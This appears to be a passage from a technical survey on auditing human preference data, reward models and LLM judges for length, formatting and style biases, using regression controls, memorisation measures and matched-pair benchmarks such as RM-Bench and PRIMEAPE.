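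Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of how the answers differ, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses the description to judge 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values, after correcting for the number of features tested.

The last step is a regression of the human labels on each feature in turn, with one control:

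$$P(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

where $y=1$ means that annotators preferred the first answer, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count. From this they calculate how much the predicted win rate changes when an answer has more of the feature than its rival and the length difference stays the same.

The first two steps do not use the labels. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which paired answers differ often enough for a label to reveal a preference. If both answers in every pair reflected secular values, or both reflected traditional ones, the labels could not reveal a preference between the two, however many there were. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the labels.

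The way a dataset's answers are generated largely determines what it can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers per prompt and was told to express diverse values. Those answers differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or raise environmental concerns. An auditor interested in refusals would learn much more from PRISM.

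Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The win-rate changes below are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Described features that predict the label | Largest rise in win rate | Largest fall in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 7 of 22 | Markdown formatting, +19 | Refusing the request, −31 |
| Community Alignment | 29 of 31 | Direct, practical suggestions, +36 | Prose instead of lists, −48 |
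| HH-RLHF | 15 of 24 | Neutral tone, or no harmful advice, +14 | Uncertainty, or help with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| PRISM | 13 of 23 | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply, +44 | Answering only "yes", −32 |
| Reddit | 12 of 25 | Concise, direct advice, +31 | Brief reply without substance, −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7 of 16 | Long, reflective essay, +10 | Fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
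| Tulu 3 | 15 of 19 | Coherent, fluent language, +43 | Short, minimal answer, −34 |

Many of these features mix presentation with content. A reply of "yes" is short, but it also leaves out most of what the user probably wanted. The short answers in Tulu 3 still lose 34 points after the adjustment for word count. The regression doesn't show whether this is because the adjustment misses part of the effect of length or because those answers really are worse.

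Some features also have opposite effects in different datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model annotate 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same set of features. Jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Training a reward model on a mixture of datasets may therefore both reward and penalize the same feature, and an audit of one dataset cannot replace an audit of another. Even within a dataset, an average can hide disagreement. In Community Alignment, answers in lists beat prose by a wide margin overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose, which suggests that the preference for lists is partly a matter of taste.

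The clearest example of confounding in the study is sustainability. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise it have a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. Another user wanted to build a first website and received advice about renewable-energy hosting. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice that resulted from the instruction to express diverse values. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

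Movva and colleagues measure how well such features predict the labels using AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The sparse features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on each dataset. The share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the features achieved ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor who checked only the listed features on HH-RLHF would therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from it.

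An experiment on LMArena data gives firmer evidence that a feature in the data shapes the reward model. Voters tended to reject refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. It was 46.2% accurate on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy on the other parts barely changed. Reversing a label also changes which answer's other features are marked as preferred, so the experiment shows the influence of those pairs rather than of refusal alone.

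Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so they could not do one step of the audit, comparing the features with verified correctness. Their results show which features go with human preference, but only indirectly which go with quality. An auditor with verified answers could rerun the regression with the same features, replacing the preference label with correctness.

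### What a reward model takes from the data

A feature that predicts the labels is only a possible shortcut, since a reward model might not use it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined what reward models take from PRISM and Community Alignment by asking how their verdict on a pair changes once they have trained on it. The measure is counterfactual memorisation:

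$$\text{CM}=\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training data}]-\mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice. If $p$ averages 0.9 when the pair is in the training data and 0.4 when it is not, CM is 0.5. The reward model has then memorised a choice that it would otherwise have got wrong. If both averages are 0.9, CM is zero, because what the model learned from other pairs was enough.

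To estimate the two averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from 5. They kept all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn the user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to held-out ones. They then trained a small network to predict the results from 84 features of each answer and from the datasets' own records, and estimated how much each feature contributed. The predictions explained 39% of the variation in CM for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment. The estimates are noisy because each pair was held out of only five runs, and the contributions are associations rather than causal effects. A smaller repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

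Length had much the same effect as it does for judge C. The reward models did better on unseen pairs when the human had chosen the longer or more complex answer. They had to memorise choices of the shorter or simpler one. They also predicted that people would prefer answers that did what the user asked, and had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal. Training on an exception to either pattern mostly taught the model about that pair.

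The strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM was model identity (which of the 21 language models wrote each answer). This information was not an input to the reward models, so they must have picked it up from the text. They scored some models' answers higher than others', and on unseen pairs they did badly when a user had chosen an answer from a less popular model. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a shortcut, but it could partly be a response to quality. Users and reward models ranked the 21 models in a similar order (rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.85), as one would expect if some models write better answers. To separate the shortcut from a response to quality, an auditor would need enough pairs in which a weaker model wrote the better answer, which is the overlap problem again.

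The reward models also memorised pairs with a large margin, where the human had rated one answer far above the other. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since easy comparisons should need no memorising. In PRISM, however, the training objective included the users' margins, which pushed the reward model towards larger score gaps on those pairs. The Community Alignment result is more informative, because the objective there did not include margins and the researchers estimated them from other users' choices.

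In Community Alignment, annotators' education also varied with when they were recruited. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no notable difference in these users' English or topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers concluded that the reward models had memorised the recruitment wave. The data can hardly separate that explanation from one based on education, because nearly everyone in the second wave had at most a secondary education and nearly everyone in the first had more.

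Verhoeven and colleagues also rebuilt Movva and colleagues' sparse autoencoder and had difficulty reproducing its features. Many of their features were strongly correlated and had almost identical descriptions. For Community Alignment, their final list includes "narrative paragraph format without bullet lists" and "written as narrative paragraphs, not a list" as separate entries. Movva and colleagues' list for that dataset also has two similar entries about prose, with falls of 48 and 35 points, each from a separate regression. However, when Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 remained significant, so most of their leading features are not duplicates. An auditor who uses a learned list should still merge near-identical entries before counting how many preferences a dataset contains.

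## Controlling for features by regression

When longer answers win more often, an auditor can use regression to estimate how often they would win if they were the same length as their rivals. Sharma and colleagues used regression to explain human labels, and it can also be applied to verdicts that a judge has already given. The coefficient on length describes how the verdicts change with length when the other differences included in the regression, such as formatting and correctness, stay the same. Differences left out of the regression can still distort this coefficient.

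### The win rate at equal length

The best-known use of the method is a correction to AlpacaEval, the benchmark on which Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4. Its makers had left length uncontrolled because people seemed to favour longer answers too, but developers could then raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

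$$P(m \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term compares the overall strength of model $m$ and baseline $b$. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length has little effect once one answer is much longer than the other. The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of prompt $x$. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, from all the models together, and fitted the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change existing scores.

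Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. In a simplified example without tanh, the log-odds of winning are 0.2 plus 0.6 for each unit of length difference. A model whose answers are one unit longer than the baseline's has log-odds of 0.8, or a win rate of 69%. At zero length difference, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55%, so the control lowers the model's win rate by 14 percentage points. If its answers were one unit shorter than the baseline's, the model would win 40% of the time, and the control would raise that to 55%.

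The correction changed the leaderboard. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model from Snorkel, with answers about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The scores also became less sensitive to instructions about length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

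Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but the p-value for the difference was 0.07, and Chatbot Arena voters may favor longer answers. The higher correlation suggests that the corrected ranking is closer to human voters' ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking measures quality. The steadier scores are also ambiguous, because if detailed answers are more useful, as Hu and colleagues' experts thought, a good measure should rise when a model gives more detail.

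A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting every answer down to a few characters, except those about as long as the baseline's and much better. The bad answers are all short, so the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the controlled win rate was 25.9%. The truncated data lack overlap because they contain no good short answers. As a partial remedy, they added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This lowered the controlled win rate to 12.2%.

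Stratification, a simpler alternative, averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. In the same tests, its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, and the truncation trick raised the win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the penalised regression. If one of the two groups contains only a handful of answers, those answers still determine half of the score.

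### When length carries quality

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, because a model affects the length of its answers and the length affects the verdict. Controlling for a mediator removes everything that acts through it, including any useful content that makes an answer longer.

In an invented example, model P writes long answers 80% of the time and model Q does so 20% of the time. For both models, 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are correct, as in the dataset for judges A and B.

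| | Model P | Model Q | Difference | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 72% | 48% | 24 points | 0 |
| Average score from judge A (correctness) | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Average score from judge B (length) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0 |

For both judges, a regression on length and model attributes 0.8 points to length and finds no difference in quality between the models. The control removes a preference unrelated to correctness for judge B, but for judge A it removes P's real 24-point advantage and attributes to length the points that the judge gave for correctness.

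Whether P deserves that advantage depends on how it arises. If P's answers are longer because they include steps that Q leaves out, the extra length comes from better work. Someone choosing a model for answers of a fixed length may still want the comparison that the regression provides. But the length coefficient will mislead someone auditing the judge unless the regression also includes correctness.

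### Style terms in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. In 2024 the research group that then ran the site introduced "style control", which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains. The ordinary leaderboard is a Bradley-Terry regression with one coefficient per model. Style control adds coefficients for the differences in length and in the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists:

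$$P(\text{left answer wins})=\sigma\big(X^\top\beta+Z^\top\gamma\big)$$

Here $X$ records which two models are competing, $\beta$ contains the models' strengths, $Z$ contains the style differences and $\gamma$ contains their coefficients. To compute each style difference, LMSYS divides the gap between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalises the result. Before normalising, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

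Small models with a polished style fell the most. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The style features are mediators here too, although LMSYS calls them confounders, because a model's style is part of what it does. The control therefore has the same weakness as in the example of P and Q. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that its analysis is observational and that a step-by-step explanation, for instance, could make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

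The site now belongs to a company called Arena, which publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. The company, then called LMArena, released the ranking code as an open-source package, so others can add their own terms. A similar leaderboard from the data company Scale AI also controls for loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

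In May 2026 Arena added two terms to its regression that are unrelated to formatting. It had begun to turn a tenth of its one-model chats into contests between two randomly sampled models. In these contests, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did a model from the same developer as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Position is an ideal feature to control for because random sampling makes it independent of quality. The case for controlling for a shared developer is less clear, since a model from the same developer might continue the conversation in a way that suits the user better.

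### Correlated features

A coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. LMSYS fitted the style terms in three combinations:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the list coefficient. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. Length could itself be a proxy for something else missing from the regression, such as completeness.

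Controlling for different features can move a model's rank in opposite directions. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 10th without controls, 8th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, 13th when it controlled for markdown alone, and 10th when it controlled for both. A claim that a model does well "after controlling for style" therefore means little without a list of the features controlled for.

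Correlated features make each other's coefficients less precise, as happened with Sharma and colleagues' two entries for agreement. The variance inflation factor measures this effect. It is $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. If length and the number of lists are the only features and have a correlation of 0.9, $R^2$ is 0.81 and the factor is about 5.3. The standard errors are then 2.3 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated features, and the auditor needs over five times as many pairs to get the same precision.

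### Citations in scientific answers

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) uses regression controls to compare how people and four judges respond to citations in answers to scientific questions. Its main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 usable comparisons between answers from 23 models, with votes from 102 researchers. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents. Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, while the fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, is a reward model that gives its verdict in words. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

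Hou and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which are regressions where some coefficients (fixed effects) are shared by the whole dataset and others (random effects) vary between groups, such as the models that wrote the answers or the subjects of the questions. Each writing model thus has its own strength, as in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, and length can matter more in one subject than in another. As a check, they ranked the 23 models by the strengths estimated from the human votes, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard.

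The regression includes three properties of the citations. One is their number, and another is the average age of the sources on a logarithmic scale. The third is their diversity, measured as the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four different sources give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same source give 0. The two controls are length in characters and unique content, which is the share of one answer's content that the other does not cover. To measure the coverage, Hou and colleagues used BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their meanings. They removed the inline citations first.

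The table shows how the chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when the difference between the answers increases by one standard deviation. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +7.5 (5.6 to 9.4) | +5.2 (3.1 to 7.2) | +6.2 (4.7 to 7.7) | +7.0 (4.6 to 9.5) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −2.1 (−3.3 to −0.9) | +1.4 (−0.3 to 3.1) | −0.4 (−1.7 to 0.9) | −12.8 (−15.8 to −9.8) |
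| Age of sources | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.5) | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.6) | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.7) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +10.1 (7.6 to 12.6) | +11.1 (8.4 to 13.8) | +9.4 (7.3 to 11.5) | 0.0 (−1.5 to 1.4) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | +11.3 (8.6 to 14.0) | +13.5 (9.9 to 17.2) | +18.0 (14.5 to 21.5) | +9.2 (6.3 to 12.0) |

People preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. The three general-purpose judges favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, whereas people showed no clear preference about length. Skywork, the fourth judge, looks free of length bias, so an auditor who tested only for length would have picked it as the safest. But it penalised citations far more strongly than people did.

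Part of the gap between people and judges may be noise, as it probably was in Contreras's verbosity ratings. Unique content has 2.7 times as large an effect on Llama as on people. If noise explained the whole gap, the other effects should also be about 2.7 times as large on Llama as on people. Llama's 7.5 points for diversity would become 2.8 for people, which is within the human interval, so people and Llama may value diversity about equally. Its 10.1 points for length would become 3.8, which is well outside the human interval. The factor of 2.7 is uncertain, because the human effect of unique content could be from 1.0 to 7.4, but the difference over length is probably real.

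The variance inflation factors are all below 2, so the features are distinct enough to estimate their effects separately. The effect of citation count is still hard to interpret because the length measure apparently includes the citations. If so, an answer with more citations and the same length contains less other text, and some of the negative effect of citations could be a preference for the text they displace.

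A second dataset, ResearchQA, gives similar results to SciArena for citations but not for length. It has only 169 usable comparisons, all between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. People again preferred diverse citations (+11.7 points) and fewer of them (−6.5), but they strongly preferred longer answers (+21.4, with an interval from 13.9 to 29.0). Length had a smaller effect on the judges Llama, Gemma and Qwen (between 5.9 and 11.2 points) than on people, whereas in SciArena it had a larger one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, the collection methods or the answers may explain the difference between the datasets. Another possible reason is that the ResearchQA regression has no term for the model that wrote each answer. If the better of the two models also writes longer answers, the length coefficient will include the effect of its other strengths.

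Hou and colleagues present all these effects as correlations. They also ran a small experiment on ResearchQA in which they altered the reference lists without changing the answers' text. Giving the sources random wrong years from the past lowered every judge's preference for the answer, and by more than implausible future years did. Yet the regression on SciArena showed no clear effect of the sources' age. The two tests use different data and don't vary quite the same thing, but the contrast is a reason not to read a coefficient near zero as proof that a judge ignores a feature. Telling the judges to disregard length was no substitute for statistical control either, since at least 97% of the verdicts on SciArena stayed the same.

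Unique content is a poor measure of quality. An invented claim counts as unique content if the other answer lacks it, and two answers that differ only in the word "not" overlap almost completely even though they contradict each other. The regression doesn't measure correctness, so some of the judges' preference for length could be a response to correct detail. The human votes partly address this problem, because any quality the researchers noticed should have raised the length coefficient for their votes too. The votes don't account for quality that influenced the judges but that the researchers missed.

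### An imperfect measure of quality

Adding correctness to the regression solves the problem only if correctness is recorded accurately. Judge A gives 2 points for correctness and none for length, but it has an apparent length effect of 0.8. Inaccurate correctness labels can leave part of that effect in place. Suppose the auditor's labels are right 80% of the time, whatever the length of the answer. Then 32 of the 40 long correct answers are labeled "correct", and so are 2 of the 10 long incorrect ones. The same calculation for the short answers gives the following groups.

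| Label | Long answers | A's average | Short answers | A's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" (56 answers) | 34 | 1.88 | 22 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| "Incorrect" (44 answers) | 16 | 1.00 | 28 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Weighting the two differences by group size gives 0.56 × 0.43 + 0.44 × 0.71, or about 0.55. A linear regression of A's scores on length and the label gives almost the same figure. Controlling for the label removes less than a third of the original 0.8, so the auditor would report a substantial length bias in a judge that has none.

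The remaining difference arises because long answers are correct more often, so 94% of the long answers labelled "correct" really are correct, compared with 73% of the short ones. Judge A scores the long ones higher only for that reason. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.55 more precise without bringing it closer to 0. More accurate labels would reduce it, but 0.33 would remain if 90% of the labels were right, and 0.19 if 95% were. For judge B, the adjusted effect is 0.8 however accurate the labels are.

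If the labellers' mistakes depend on length, the error can go the other way. Suppose they mistake half of the long incorrect answers for correct ones and get everything else right. Among the answers labelled "correct", A's scores then average 1.78 for the long ones and 2 for the short ones. The adjusted effect of length is about −0.14, so a judge whose scores don't depend on length would appear to penalise it. Labels from people who trust long or confident answers could produce this pattern.

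An auditor can at least find out how large the problem is by carefully rechecking a random sample of the labels and counting the errors for long and short answers separately. The auditor can then use the error rates to calculate the adjusted effect that a judge like A would produce. If that effect is 0.55 and the judge under test shows 0.6, the regression gives almost no evidence that the judge responds to length.

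## Comparing answers matched on quality

Regression adjusts for quality after the judge has given its verdicts. An auditor can instead choose matched pairs of answers beforehand, which leaves less to adjust for. The two answers in a pair either have similar quality and differ in a feature such as length, or have the same length and differ in quality. A full test needs both kinds of pair, as the table shows for judges A, B and C and for a judge D that picks at random.

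| Judge | Same quality, different length | Same length, different quality |
|---|---|---|
| A (quality only) | No preference | Better answer |
| B (length only) | Longer answer | No preference |
| C (both) | Longer answer | Better answer |
| D (neither) | No preference | No preference |

If the auditor ran only the equal-quality half, A and D would look the same, so a judge that can't tell good answers from bad could pass as unbiased. If the auditor ran only the equal-length half, C would look as good as A.

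Even together, the two halves don't show how much weight the judge gives each property. Judge C, which weights length twice as heavily as correctness, would get the same results in both halves as a judge with those weights reversed. Only conflict pairs, which pair a short correct answer with a long incorrect one, can distinguish the two judges.

### Expanding and truncating answers

*Judging the Judges* uses matched pairs to test five prompted judges for verbosity bias. In 50 expansion pairs, a language model lengthened a base answer without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. In 25 truncation pairs, the judges compared a full answer, averaging 485 words, with a copy cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length.

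A judge that responds only to length should choose the longer answer in both sets. A judge that responds only to quality should rate the answers as tied or slightly favour the base answer in the expansion pairs, and choose the full answer in the truncation pairs. A judge that responds to neither should show no preference in either set. The expansion score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

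| Judge | Expansion score | Chose the full answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The paper concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of content, while Claude and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality. The truncation pairs give this limited support, because the longer answer is also the better one, so a judge that considered only length would choose it too. The pairs rule out a simple preference for short answers, which helps in interpreting Claude's result. But the test has no pairs of equal length and different quality, which would distinguish a judge like B from one like C.

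Comparing the two sets partly makes up for this. In both, the longer answer is almost three times as long as the shorter one. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never called a tie, its score of +0.40 means it chose the longer answer in 70% of the expansion pairs, compared with 100% of the truncation pairs. A judge that responded only to the ratio of lengths should have chosen the longer answer at similar rates in both sets. But the difference in length is much larger in the truncation pairs (about 300 words, compared with 114), so a judge that responded to the number of extra words could also produce this result.

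The sample is also small. With 50 pairs and no ties, the 95% margin of error is between 0.25 and 0.28, so the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference, and Flash's score is borderline. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the base answer. The analysis includes these pairs and scores them by actual length, so it counts the unpadded base answer as the longer one.

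The prompt also affects the score. When the instructions required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. An auditor should therefore test a prompted judge with the exact prompt that will be used in practice.

### Crossing correctness with style

*RM-Bench* includes both the equal-style pairs and the conflict pairs that the verbosity test lacks. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

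For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers used reference answers or unit tests to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers, and annotators checked both versions. For safety, the correct answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it only sounds harmful. GPT-4o then removed the markdown to make the plain versions and summarised those to make the concise ones.

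In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to the correct answer, which says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66.

The benchmark groups the nine comparisons into three sets. In Easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In Normal pairs, the styles match. In Hard pairs, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, so these are conflict pairs. With "elaborate style" in place of "length" in the definitions of the invented judges, A would score 100% on all three sets and D would score 50%. B would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, and C would score 100%, 100% and 0%. B and D would both average 50%, so the average alone cannot distinguish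 a judge that responds only to style from one that chooses at random.

The first two rows of the next table come from *RM-Bench*, and the other two from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a later series of reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −0.4 |
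| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.2 |

The last column is a rough estimate based on the log-odds of each accuracy, ln(p/(1−p)). The log-odds on Normal pairs measure the effect of correctness, and half the difference between Easy and Hard measures the effect of style. For the 2024 Skywork model, the log-odds are 2.09 on Easy pairs, 1.08 on Normal and −0.14 on Hard, so the effect of correctness is 1.08 and that of style is (2.09 + 0.14)/2, or 1.11. The two almost cancel in Hard pairs, so accuracy there is close to chance. SOLAR has a negative value because it did better when the correct answer was plainer. The estimate pools prompts of different difficulty, so small differences between models mean little.

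The strongest reward models now score far higher than those of 2024, when the highest average was 70.1%. The best Skywork-V2 model averages 96.0%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a judge built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B, but only 84.2% for a version built on a larger model from the same family. Scores also vary widely within the Skywork-V2 series, so a recent model may still be swayed by style.

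The Hard score can mislead an auditor who reads it alone. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model with new weights on its training pairs. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs and from 70.6% to 69.1% on Normal pairs. By the log-odds estimate, the effect of style fell from 1.3 times that of correctness to about half of it, but the model became no better at recognising correct answers. Wang and colleagues used losses on *RM-Bench* to set those weights, so the improvement might be smaller on other pairs.

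Other attempts to reduce style bias show the same trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods consistently raised Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy. Some loss on Easy pairs is unavoidable if a reward model often can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without relying on style. If Easy accuracy falls below Normal accuracy, however, the model has probably begun to penalise elaborate answers. According to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), this can happen in reward models that score several qualities separately, when a penalty on verbosity outweighs the longer answer's higher score for usefulness.

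Normal pairs are also imperfectly matched. In the chat prompts, the incorrect detailed answers average 406 tokens in plain text and the correct ones 351, so a judge that favours length will lose some accuracy even when the styles are nominally the same. In mathematics, the averages are almost identical, at 504 and 500.

More broadly, constructed pairs may not resemble real answers. Models seldom get just one word wrong in an otherwise correct answer, and a summary of a long answer may differ from an answer that was short from the start. *RM-Bench* reports that, across four reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of language models trained with those reward models (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark. This is encouraging, but four reward models are too few to settle whether the scores matter in practice.

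### Finding matches in existing data

An auditor who wants to use real answers can look for pairs that people consider equal. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on any of them. Twelve prompted judges then made the same comparisons. Where people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases on average. This figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. For overall quality, it was 69.5%.

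These percentages exclude pairs that the judge also called a tie, so they don't show how often length affects the verdict. Suppose one judge calls 90 of 100 matched pairs a tie and picks the longer answer in 7 of the other 10, while another never calls a tie and picks the longer answer in 70. The percentage is 70% for both judges, but the second judge's preference affects ten times as many pairs.

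A more serious objection is that ties may hide small differences in quality, since an annotator may call a tie when the difference is hard to notice or too small to matter. If the longer answers in those pairs are slightly better, a judge that responds only to quality will also tend to choose them. This is plausible in *PRIMEAPE*, where people preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of all comparisons (counting a tie as half).

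The ties may also mean different things in different languages. For naturalness, annotators called a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. Only one person labelled each pair, so there is no way to measure how often annotators would have agreed. Answers that tie on one criterion can still differ in overall quality. Annotators called a tie in 94.6% of pairs for safety but only 13.8% for overall quality. The best matches are therefore the ties on overall quality, of which there are about 300.

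The auditor could test for hidden differences by asking several new people to compare the tied pairs without the option of a tie. If they choose the longer answer 55% of the time, the auditor should compare the judge's figure with 55% instead of 50%. The auditor could also check whether the judge's preference for longer answers grows with the difference in length. Across all pairs in *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured the longer answer for overall quality 9.1 percentage points more than people did when it was at least twice as long, but 0.2 points less when the lengths were within 25% of each other. A response to length would produce this pattern, though Mikhailov and colleagues caution that content varies with length. The answers also come from different models, and only pairs in which the same model wrote both answers can rule out a preference for a particular model's writing.

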